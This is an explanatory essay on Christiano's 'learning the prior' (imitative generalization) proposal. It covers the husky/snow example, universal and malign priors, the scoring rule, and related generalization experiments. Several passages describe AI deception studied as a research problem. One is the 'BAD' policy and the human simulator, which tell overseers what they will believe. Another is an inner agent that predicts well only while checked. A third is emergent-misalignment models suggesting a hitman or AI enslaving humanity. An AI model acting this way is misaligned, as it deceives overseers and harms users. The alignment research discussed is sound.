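# Learning the Human Prior: Can Human-Like Reasoning Use Machine-Learned Concepts?

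## What it means to learn the human prior

Learning the prior is a proposed method for making a machine-learning system generalize from data as a well-informed person would. Paul Christiano introduced it in *Learning the prior* (2020). Beth Barnes worked on the idea with him at the AI company OpenAI, and her *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) gave the example about dogs that is usually used to explain it.

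Suppose some people have to sort unlabeled photographs of dogs by breed. They are familiar with dogs in general, but they can't tell most breeds apart and have no guidebook. They do have a separate set of photographs, each labeled with the correct breed. Every husky in the labeled set stands on snow, but some of the huskies in the unlabeled set stand on grass.

Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: a husky is a big, furry dog that resembles a wolf, or a husky is whatever appears in a picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half. On the new photographs, the white-pixel rule misses every husky on grass. Almost anyone would choose the first rule, even someone who has never seen a husky, because people already know that the name of a breed describes the animal and not the ground under it. A neural network starts without that knowledge and may well learn the white-pixel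 rule.

D is the labelled data that a system learns from, and D* (sometimes written D′) is the set of new cases it must answer. A prior is what a learner considers likely before it sees the data. The human prior is the plausibility that people assign to a hypothesis before they look at D. A network's prior is its built-in tendency to fit some patterns rather than others, which depends on how the training goes. For example, Christiano suggests that training may yield the network with the smallest weights, the one that the training algorithm reaches most easily, or the one that best tolerates the random removal of some of its units. He thinks none of these comes close to what a person would believe after studying D.

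The network's prior matters because the huskies in D stand on snow and those in D* stand on grass. Training and test cases are independent and identically distributed (IID) when they are random draws from the same source. If D* were IID with D, its huskies would stand on snow too, and the white-pixel rule would do no harm. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Under a shift, two rules that were equally good on D can give different answers, and only the prior determines which one the network uses.

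This proposal has its own term, "background model", for the facts, rules and estimates that a person takes as given when making a prediction. Christiano writes it as Z and Barnes as z. In the dog example, it would be a set of breed descriptions, including one of the wolf-like dog.

### Huskies and wolves in 2016

Barnes's example resembles a well-known earlier experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The paper introduced LIME, a technique that explains a single output of a classifier by marking the parts of the input that most influenced it. To test whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, the researchers built one on purpose. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, the reverse of Barnes's arrangement. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical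 classifier, on these photographs, using features from an early layer of Inception, Google's pretrained image-recognition network. The classifier labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, of which eight were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The shift from 12 to 25 is large, although the sample is small, as the authors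 acknowledge, and some of the change may come from the students having had a second look at the photographs.

The experiment measured whether people can recognize a bad rule once they see it, not how often training produces one. Retellings tend to omit this distinction. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022), for instance, presents the case as a typical example of undesired bias without mentioning that Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced the bias themselves.

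A less famous experiment in the same paper comes closer to Christiano's idea. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a standard collection of newsgroup posts. It was right on 94.0% of the held-out posts from that collection, but on only 57.3% of a fresh set of web pages about the same two subjects, 819 for each, where guessing would give 50%. The collection happened to contain message headers and authors' names that gave the answer away but meant nothing elsewhere. The researchers then showed LIME's explanations to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, and asked them to strike out words that ought not to matter. After three rounds, which took less than eleven minutes of worker time per run, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed. The workers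 contributed their sense of which words could plausibly bear on the question. That is only part of the human prior, because they could remove features but not supply missing ones.

Later work has found the same fault in image classifiers that nobody had deliberately made faulty. *Spawrious* (2023) is a benchmark of dog breeds in which each breed's usual background changes between training and testing. In one of its harder versions, the dogs shown on snow in training were mostly Labradors, but at test time the dachshunds appeared on snow. The classifier's most common error in that version was to label dachshunds as Labradors. The benchmark's designers had arranged the backgrounds, but the training was ordinary, and each breed had the same number of images. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) studied errors on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection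 used to test image classifiers. Misleading correlations accounted for up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects at the time, and a much smaller share for living things. One model labeled a picture of a ski mask and mountains "ski", although there were no skis in it.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined how a classifier separates Siberian huskies from the very similar Alaskan malamutes. Most of the features it relied on were parts of a dog's head, but they also included grass and the tops of people's heads. Pasting a person into the lower right corner of sixty photographs lowered the average score for "Siberian husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, the same as the score for "Alaskan malamute". Pasting a blank patch there instead lowered the husky score only to 0.342. The worry behind Barnes's example is therefore justified, although in ordinary photographs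 the background more often influences the classifier's answer than determines it.

### The idea and its aims

Christiano's example is forecasting. D holds questions about the last few years with their now-known answers, and D* holds questions about the years ahead. If both are small, a person can read D, learn from it and answer D* without machine learning. If D* is large but D is still small, people can answer a random sample of D*, and a network can learn from their answers how they would answer the rest. The problem is hard when D is also large, with perhaps billions of examples, because a person has time to read only a few pages.

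Instead of having people read all of D, learning the prior searches for a background model that people find plausible and that helps them predict the answers in D, scoring each candidate on both counts together. A person who accepts the background model only has to judge what it implies for one example at a time. The search needs far more judgements than people can supply, so models trained to imitate their judgements supply most of them. People then take the best candidate as given and answer a random sample of D*, and a network learns to imitate those answers and gives the rest. In the dog example, the white-pixel rule fits D as well as the right rule but is less plausible, so the people who label D* get a description of a wolf-like dog instead and recognize the husky on grass. Human reasoning therefore handles the change from snow to grass, and the network only has to generalize from some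 cases in D* to others from the same distribution.

Barnes grants that for dogs this would be far more trouble than it is worth, since in practice one would give the workers a guide to the breeds or let them study D and make their own notes. The scheme is worth using only when no guide exists and the pattern in the data is too complicated for people to work out from examples. This is the case for the questions Christiano cares about, such as what will follow from a plan that an AI system proposes.

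Christiano wants the result to meet three demands. First, people should be able to inspect what the system has learned from D, which they cannot easily do with a network's weights. Second, the system should generalize in ways that people would endorse. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he argues that ordinary networks do not, and that this is dangerous because a capable model might come to give the answers that look right to people instead of the ones it has grounds to think true. Third, the method should be competitive, meaning that it should cost little more, and perform little worse, than training a network directly on the data, since few developers would use a safe method that is much weaker than the unsafe one.

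It is hard to have all of these at once. A few pages of text are easy to inspect, but Christiano points out that a forecaster who has read a few pages can't forecast nearly as well as one who has practised on D for years. He wants forecasts at least as good as those of a network fitted to D whenever the new cases resemble the old. That requires a much larger background model, perhaps a whole library, and no one can read a library before answering each question. His proposed solution relies on two methods that alignment researchers had already proposed for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for an unaided person.

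Amplification lets a person answer a hard question by splitting it into parts that AI assistants answer. A model can then learn to imitate the person and the assistants working together, and copies of that model can serve as better assistants for harder questions. Debate trains two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which side is right, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

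With either method, a person could use a background model without reading most of it. In a debate over a forecast, for example, each side would cite the few passages of the library that bear on the question. When Christiano wrote, it was an open question whether amplification and debate work well enough for this. Beyond their usual task, his scheme also requires them to produce sound judgements of how plausible a background model is.

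### From 2020 to 2022

Christiano published *Learning the prior* on 5 July 2020. He was excited about it but wrote that the post was not "anywhere close to a convincing argument for feasibility", and he acknowledged that the approach might fail for philosophical reasons or require too many resources. If something like it worked, he expected the credit to go to whoever found the precise version, and his post to be a footnote.

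Barnes's account followed in January 2021. Barnes left out amplification, so the people in the scheme reason unaided, and called this simpler form imitative generalization because its models only imitate how people generalize. Several later readers found the idea much easier to grasp in this form. Barnes was as careful as Christiano about its status, calling it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

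Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote the first detailed criticism, *Learning the smooth prior*, the same month, on 15 January 2021. His main objection was that the scheme requires people to assign a single probability to a large body of overlapping statements, and they have no clear way to do this. He also suspected that the best version of the scheme might be equivalent to debate, but he no longer quite believed this by the time he finished writing. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, published the document in April 2022 with his own comments and an exchange between Irving and his colleague Rohin Shah.

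Christiano had meanwhile left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In December 2021 it published its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. The report addresses the related problem of how to get a trained model to report what it has learned. It tries to rule out the human simulator, a model that instead reports what a person would believe. The problem is hardest when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's internal concepts do not correspond to the concepts people use. Learning the prior faces the same obstacle, because a background model has to express in human terms whatever a network could have learned from D.

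The fullest independent treatment is *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which Spencer Becker-Kahn, a mathematician by training, posted under a pen name on 15 July 2022. Becker-Kahn works through the scheme step by step and is most uncertain about what sort of object the background model is, how to construct it and how people would use it. Near the end, Becker-Kahn asks whether to give up and work instead on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The question is left undecided, partly because the difficulties had come to seem more fundamental with further thought.

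## Why a neural network's own prior was thought unsafe

A classifier that fails to recognize a husky on grass is a nuisance, but not obviously a danger. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that a poor prior would hold back well-meaning AI systems more than harmful ones, even though people will build both from neural networks if those are what works. He reasons that a bad prior does more damage on some kinds of question than on others, and that a system with simple enough aims may never need to answer the kinds it damages most. His argument comes from the theory of ideal prediction, and he thinks it carries over to neural networks.

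### Universal priors

In that theory, a prior gives a probability to every possible sequence of data. A prior P is universal if, for any rival prior Q that a computer could calculate, there is a constant c greater than zero such that, for every sequence x,

P(x) > c × Q(x).

The constant may depend on Q but not on x, so however good Q is, P is worse by at most a fixed factor.

The best-known example is the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes it as a weighting over all programs that output a string, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives its two familiar defects. No computer can calculate it, and it depends on the choice of machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure length. The usual answer to the second is that different Solomonoff priors converge as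 data accumulate.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the number of examples. If a predictor's loss on each example is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the definition implies that P's total loss over the sequence exceeds Q's by less than log(1/c) bits. For a prior over programs, log(1/c) is roughly the length of the shortest program for Q. If that program is a million bits long, the excess over a billion examples averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per example, which is negligible. Over a thousand examples, the same bound allows an average excess of about a thousand bits per example, which is too loose to be useful.

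The bound also limits only the total error, not where in the sequence the errors fall. A predictor could match its rival on all of D and make all its mistakes on D*. If nobody knows the right answers for D*, those mistakes never affect its score.

### Direct and indirect models

Christiano next distinguishes two kinds of programs in a universal prior. Direct models describe the world itself, for example its laws and initial conditions. Indirect models describe something that makes its own predictions, and they output those predictions. He acknowledges that the line between the two isn't sharp.

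His simplest example is a clumsy programming language in which every character has to be written ten times. Suppose the pattern in the data takes 1,000 characters to write in an ordinary language, and so 10,000 in the clumsy one. A randomly drawn program could instead start with an interpreter for the ordinary language and then describe the pattern in that language. If the interpreter is 100 characters long without the repetition, it takes 1,000 characters in the clumsy language, and the pattern takes another 1,000. Only 2,000 characters have to be right by chance instead of 10,000, so the most likely explanation of the data uses the interpreter. The clumsy prior is still universal, but nearly all of its weight has moved to a better prior inside it.

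Christiano then puts a reasoning agent in the interpreter's place. Drawing programs at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like, even in a good language. An intelligent being that knew nothing about its surroundings could do better just by thinking. It could rule out every hypothesis that fails to explain its existence, along with those in which nothing it does matters. He says this removes the overwhelming majority of programs and so makes the real world far more probable. If a short program can specify such a being, it may shorten the description of the data by more than its own length, in which case the best explanation of the data is an agent trying to predict them.

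This is the most disputed part of the argument. In its strongest form, the agents live in some other simple universe and skew their predictions to influence ours. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly accepts this idea after having thought it plainly wrong. Wyeth was persuaded by the fact that Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a robot's sensors and not from, say, the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants look for decision-makers provides much of that specification without extra bits. But such a universe would also need simple laws, intelligent life that evolves early, inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other universes, and enough computing power to simulate them. Wyeth guesses that the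 prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a question closer to neural networks, which have a limited size and running time. One argued that a general learner that runs some program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program, so going through a learner wouldn't help. Another answered that, for even a moderately complex world, a description of the world is easily longer than a description of many learners. Who is right depends on how short a good learner can be, and neither gave a figure. Christiano also says little to connect the theory to practice. He notes that networks, like programs, form a very broad class of hypotheses, and says that his points apply equally well to networks.

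### Answers that nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), published a month before *Learning the prior*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on other universes. A model that predicts very well what Alice will say next probably has some internal representation of what she is thinking. We can check its prediction by waiting for Alice to speak, but we can't check a report of her thoughts that way.

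Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that has learned to give checkable answers also provides it correctly. For instance, a model that has learned to forecast the next day might also forecast the next month. He calls all other information inaccessible.

Developers want the model to put its representation of Alice's thoughts into words. They can reward it for correct answers where they can check, and for plausible, consistent answers elsewhere. But a policy of giving whatever answer the developers will score highest, which Christiano labels BAD, does at least as well. This policy gives the truth on questions they can check, because the truth scores best there, and otherwise gives the answer they would believe. It scores higher than honesty when the truth looks wrong to them.

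BAD may also be simpler to learn. It only has to swap one question for another, and a capable model has already learned enough about people to answer the substitute question. An honest policy also has to learn how to translate the model's internal representations into words. If training favours simple solutions, it will tend to favour BAD. The human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which reports what someone watching a vault through a camera would believe, is a later version of the same policy.

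Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives an example. Trainers mark a model wrong when it says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and right when it says that sticking a fork in an electrical socket gives a severe shock. Both marks fit the rule "tell the truth", but they also fit "say what the top-voted answer on Quora would say" (Quora is a website where the public answers questions). The marks don't determine which rule the model learns, just as the snowy photographs didn't.

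The claim about simplicity is the weak point in this argument. As one reader told Christiano, an honest model has to determine which true statements are relevant, how precise to be and what to explain. Like the other policy, it needs some representation of what its listeners want to know, so the gap in complexity between the two may be small.

### Two worries and a reply

One of Christiano's two worries is about what a network learns. The simplest version of "make good predictions" may not extend to the questions that people most need answered, such as whether a plan would leave them in a good position next year. A system whose goal is easy to check does not need those answers. People who can guide their decisions only by checkable measures would then be at a disadvantage. Christiano compares them to a company that bases every decision on tests of easily measured quantities. Its code would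 become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither.

The other worry is that the model could contain an agent with its own aims. Almost any long-term aim would give the agent a reason to predict well while people are checking its predictions, so it could do well throughout training and stop once the checks stopped, even if its aim had nothing to do with prediction. Christiano thought it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice, though he called them "huge obstructions from a theoretical perspective". His preferred remedy was to give the outer system a prior so good that no agent inside it could do better, and learning the prior was his best guess at how to get one.

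Rohin Shah summarized the argument soon after it appeared and doubted that the scheme was necessary. Shah granted that it would reward a system for generalizing as people do, but rewarding human-like answers does not guarantee a human-like reasoner. A system might still seek power and give the expected answers only as a means to it. Developers would need techniques for dealing with misaligned learned goals anyway, and Shah thought these might also remove the problem of unsafe priors. Developers could then do without a human-like prior and avoid the scheme, which looked much harder to carry out than ordinary training.

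Shah's reply is more convincing for an agent with its own aims than for a model that has no aims but extrapolates badly. The husky classifier has no goal of misleading anyone, so a method for removing bad goals would leave its white-pixel rule in place.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 bear mainly on one basic premise of Christiano's case, that networks generalize in ways people would not endorse. None of them tests whether the simplest good predictor contains an agent, and none supplies the network with people's judgements of plausibility. Researchers also usually start with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The prior it applies to those examples is therefore no longer the bare network's, and it includes much of what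 people find plausible.

The most striking result is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband and saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

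"Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the 6,000 examples, so which one the model learned depended on its own tendencies, as with the huskies. Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of comparison models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code but with the user explicitly asking for it, for example for teaching purposes. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content.

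A person might well draw that inference too, since someone who adds security holes to a stranger's program without telling them probably means harm. But nobody would endorse the model then behaving like that person. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can generalize in unwanted ways, but weaker evidence that the cause is an inhuman sense of what is plausible.

Safety training is not the whole cause either. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not been trained as an assistant. It answered everything with code, so they put their questions inside a small web application. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while those trained on secure code did not. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact rates because some answers were both insecure code and misaligned.

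In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity that each test question produced before narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmless the answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. For one model and one dataset, the researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that learned the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, and found no meaningful one. These results are evidence that what Christiano calls the prior partly explains how the model generalized, but they are not evidence that the prior favours agents.

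*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect turned out to come from the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This weakens the idea that narrow training gives a model a stable bad character. But response length has little to do with good conduct, just as white pixels have little to do with a dog's breed, so a model that generalizes by it is an example of Christiano's complaint.

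Measurement is part of the difficulty. Most studies ask the model between a handful and about fifty questions, and their results shift with the choice of questions and of the AI model that judges the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination. They left out items that overlapped with the training subject and tested eight models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless responses. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect comes from the harmful responses. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single broad rule such as "be harmful" seems too simple to describe what they learned. Domingues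 and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, and they consider it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

### Trying to set the prior with reading material

If a model's earlier training shapes how it generalizes, a developer might hope to improve its prior simply by having it read suitable text first. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested one version of this on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Midtraining comes between general training on text and later training on tasks. One copy of the model read 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (word fragments), in which fictional AI systems face a temptation and behave well. A second copy read the same number of documents in which they behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and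 reasoning. None had safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. The gaps were smaller than in an earlier study with the same material, in which models scored about 75% after the good stories and 60% after the bad. On five of seven tests of ordinary conversation, scores were similar after the good and bad stories. On one of the other two, which measures concern for people's long-term well-being, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better. On tests in which the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

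This is a negative result for one training method, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The experiment doesn't test learning the prior itself, but it suggests that training a network on many stories about a disposition won't necessarily make the network show that disposition in distant cases. That is discouraging for anyone hoping for a shortcut to a better prior.

### Easy questions and hard ones

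The argument about inaccessible information concerns questions whose answers people can't check. Researchers often approximate this situation by training a model on easy questions and testing it on hard ones whose answers they do know. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with six standard question sets in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They fitted a formula from educational testing to the results of thousands of language models to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. In this formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). They then divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

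Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. As the gap widened, the benefit shrank, and eventually the models did worse than with no extra training, whether the test questions were harder or easier. On one collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones. Earlier results were more encouraging. For example, Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier studies' coarser groupings and use of human difficulty ratings.

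The training method probably matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler problems improved on more complex ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Kordi and colleagues used that method throughout, so the two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it produces itself, generalized best. But the gains were almost zero or negative when the test presented the same procedure in a different form. A person who understood a procedure would expect to recognize it in a new form, so this failure looks more like a sign of a foreign prior than the trouble with harder problems does.

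*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model practises and a teacher model corrects its attempts. Students that practised only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics learned something useful, but generally did worse than those given a broad mixture. Broad coverage evidently helps, but it doesn't solve Christiano's problem, because there the training data can't include correct answers to the hard questions.

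These findings resemble Christiano's worry but don't confirm it. When a model trained on easy questions fails on hard ones, the most likely reason is that it lacks the skill or has lost some of it. Nothing in the experiments indicates that the model could have answered correctly but gave a more pleasing answer instead. The largest model that Kordi and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's much larger systems.

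They also compared how difficult questions were for language models with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, while in a broad set of professional and academic questions, those with longer answers were slightly easier. So if a person judges a new question to be no harder than the training questions, that gives little assurance that it will be no harder for a network.

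## The scoring rule: plausibility to people plus fit to the data

Christiano treats the two easier versions of his forecasting example as warm-ups for the scoring rule. In the first, a person reads all of D and makes every forecast. In the second, a network, f, learns to predict the forecasts of people who have read D. (The second also works for a large D if each new question depends on only a small part of it, which a person can look up.)

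When D as a whole is too large to read, Christiano replaces the person who has read it with one who takes a background model z as given. For a question x and a possible answer y, f then learns to predict this person's forecast, P(y|x, z), for whichever z it receives. That leaves the choice of z, and he chooses the one that maximizes

log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y|x, z),

where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D, and Prior(z) is the probability that people would give to the background material being true before they had seen any of D. The first term measures plausibility to people and the sum measures fit to the data. Judging Prior(z) for a long text is difficult, and so is searching through texts, but the rule is the same however anyone does either.

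The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. One nat is a factor of e (about 2.72) in probability, or about 1.44 bits. Since no probability exceeds 1, every term is zero or negative, and the best z has the total closest to zero. An answer that people gave a 90% probability lowers the total by 0.11 nats, one at 50% by 0.69 and one at 1% by 4.6. If a z leads people to give zero probability to an answer in D, the total is minus infinity, so a single example can eliminate that z.

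Charlie Steiner asked Christiano what would stop f from absorbing facts about D and so predicting well regardless of which z it received. Christiano replied that training does not reward this, because f is trained to match what a person would answer given z, not the true answer. People who rely on a worthless z forecast badly, so a good imitation of them does too. Knowledge about D can therefore raise the score only if it is in z, where people can see it.

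### Where the rule comes from

Becker-Kahn derives the rule by imagining a person who could read the whole of D after all. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this person should then assign to z:

P(z|D) = P(D|z) × P(z) / P(D).

P(D) is the same for every z, so it has no effect on which z comes out on top. Taking logarithms of the rest leaves log P(z), which is the plausibility term, plus log P(D|z). Here P(D|z) is the probability, for someone who accepts z, that all the answers in D come out as they did, taking the questions as given. Nobody can judge a billion answers jointly. But if the answers are independent of one another once z is fixed, their joint probability is the product of the separate ones, and

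log P(D|z) = Σ log P(y|x, z).

Replacing the person's own P with the network's imitation f gives Christiano's formula. The independence assumption lets people judge one example at a time.

Becker-Kahn's stated assumption is that the points of D were picked independently. The derivation needs a slightly different assumption, that a person who has accepted z would learn nothing about one answer from hearing another. Picking the questions at random doesn't ensure this. Suppose 100 of the questions in D all depend on whether there was a recession in a certain year, and there was one. People relying on one background model had put the chance of a recession at 40%, and people relying on another had put it at 20%. Only one event has happened, so the evidence favours the first model by a factor of 2, or 0.69 nats. But the sum counts the event 100 times and favours the first model by 69 nats, a factor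 of about 10^30.

A better z can fix this. If z includes that year's recession, knowing one of the 100 answers no longer helps predict the others, and the sum is correct again. So the assumption is partly a requirement that z contain whatever the examples have in common. Thirty pictures of the same dog in a photograph collection cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

The logarithm can also be justified without Bayes' rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and local if the score depends only on the probability they gave to what happened. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that the logarithmic score is the only rule with both properties, apart from trivial changes of scale. With another rule, people using z might score better by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

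### Barnes's four steps

In an appendix to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes turns the formula into a procedure that trains three models, using yes-or-no questions for simplicity.

The first step is to collect two sorts of judgement from people. For the candidates under consideration, they judge how plausible z is. For the examples in D, they judge how plausible y is as an answer to x, assuming z. One model learns to predict the judgements about z, and another learns to predict the judgements about answers. (The people had better not know that the answers they see are the correct ones, or they could rate them all highly whatever z contained.)

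The next step is to search for the z with the highest total score. The search uses the two models' outputs instead of people's judgements, because comparing even a thousand candidates on a billion examples would take a trillion judgements.

In Barnes's third step, which runs alongside the search, people judge some of the new candidates the search reaches, and the developers retrain both models on those judgements. Without this retraining, the models would have to extrapolate to candidates unlike any that people had judged, and a search for the highest score would tend to pick those the models overrated. The scheme would then suffer from the distribution shift it was supposed to avoid. Christiano makes the task sound more manageable by pointing out that f only has to be accurate near the current z.

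The last step is labelling D*. People use the winning candidate, z*, to judge possible answers, and the third model learns from their judgments to answer the remaining questions. That model works on IID data, and it doesn't need z* as an input because z* no longer changes. Barnes expects the three models to share weights in practice.

Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask people for any of these probabilities directly. Instead, people would compare two candidates, or two data points, and the models would learn from the comparisons. Christiano likewise suggests that people may find it easier to report the ratio of two priors than either prior alone. The formula adds plausibility to fit, so both must be in the same units. A ratio of 1,000 converts directly into 6.9 nats, but knowing only that people prefer one candidate to another doesn't tell us by how many nats.

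### The husky in numbers

Suppose people find the wolf-like account of huskies 1,000 times more plausible than the snow rule. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the wolf-like account starts with a lead of 6.9 nats. In Barnes's example the two accounts fit D equally well, so their sums are equal and the lead remains 6.9 nats however many photographs D holds.

Suppose the snow rule fits slightly better, by 0.02 nats per photograph. If people who follow the wolf-like account typically give the correct label a probability of 90%, people who follow the snow rule need to give it only 91.8%. Such a difference could easily arise, because anyone can see snow, but people hesitate between a husky and a malamute when judging which looks like a wolf. Over 100 photographs the snow rule gains 2 nats, which is too little to offset its lower plausibility. It draws level at about 345 photographs, and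 at 500 it has gained 10 nats and leads by 3.1, which makes it 22 times as probable as the wolf-like account.

The wolf-like account's initial lead grows only with the logarithm of people's odds, whereas the snow rule's gain from better fit is proportional to the amount of data. Even if people found the wolf-like account a million times more plausible, its lead would only double to 13.8 nats, and the snow rule would need about 690 photographs to overcome it. The human prior therefore determines the choice between accounts that fit almost equally well, but on a large dataset, small, consistent gains in fit outweigh it.

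This is a general property of Bayesian methods. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* describes the limiting case, in which the model with the best expected logarithmic score ends up with the highest posterior probability. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) derives the same behaviour by dividing the objective by the number of examples, n. The fit becomes an average, which converges as data accumulate, and the prior's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a billion examples, a thousandfold advantage in plausibility offsets a difference in fit of only seven billionths of a nat per example.

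Usually this is good, because evidence should overcome prejudice. Here it does harm because D contains no husky on grass. The 500 photographs are good evidence that the snow rule predicts the labels of photographs like those in D, but the sum counts the gain in full even though they provide very little evidence about other photographs.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described a more worrying source of small gains. Training data nearly always contain some mistakes and quirks, and a model that reasons about how the labels were produced can get those examples right where an accurate description of the world would get them wrong. Even rare errors can matter. Suppose that 3 labels in 1,000 are wrong, in a way that someone who knew the labellers' habits could predict. A description of dogs might allow for this error rate without indicating which labels are wrong. An account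 that predicts every label, mistakes included, would beat it by an average of about 0.02 nats per photograph, the same margin by which the snow rule won.

The search can also consider a third account, which describes the wolf-like dog and adds that the huskies in this collection were photographed on snow. People who accept it can use the snow as a clue in D, so it could fit as well as the snow rule, but they have no reason to expect snow in D*. If the added remark makes this account 50 times less plausible than the plain wolf-like one, it is still 20 times more plausible than the snow rule, a lead of 3 nats. If the two fit D equally well, that lead stays the same however large D becomes. So the human prior can still work when D is large, provided that for every implausible rule that fits well, the search also finds a plausible one that fits as well.

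Barnes gives the hard case of the candidate "copy the output of this big neural net", which would do extremely well on D and teach people nothing. People have to mark it down as implausible, but its advantage in fit grows with every example and would eventually outweigh any fixed penalty. Barnes hopes that whatever structure can be extracted from the network and shown to people will make a better candidate than blind trust in it. By the same arithmetic as before, if people found the explained version a million times more plausible and D held a billion examples, the explained version could lose only about 14 billionths of a nat per example before it scored worse, so it would have to capture practically everything in the network that helps with D.

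Developers could also give the data less weight. McLatchie and colleagues' more general formula has a setting for this, and in their theorems n examples count roughly as much as √n examples do under the ordinary rule. The snow rule would then need about 119,000 photographs to catch up instead of 345. This only postpones the problem, and delays the correction of people's mistaken beliefs by just as much.

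### One hypothesis or a whole posterior

In the husky example, each z is a single account that is either true or false. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation chooses the most probable account given the data and discards every other account the data left open. At 345 photographs, the wolf-like account and the snow rule are about equally probable, but MAP estimation keeps only one, and adding or removing a photograph can reverse the choice. A full posterior would give each about half the probability. At 500 photographs, it would still give the wolf-like account about 4%, which would slightly affect the prediction for a husky on grass.

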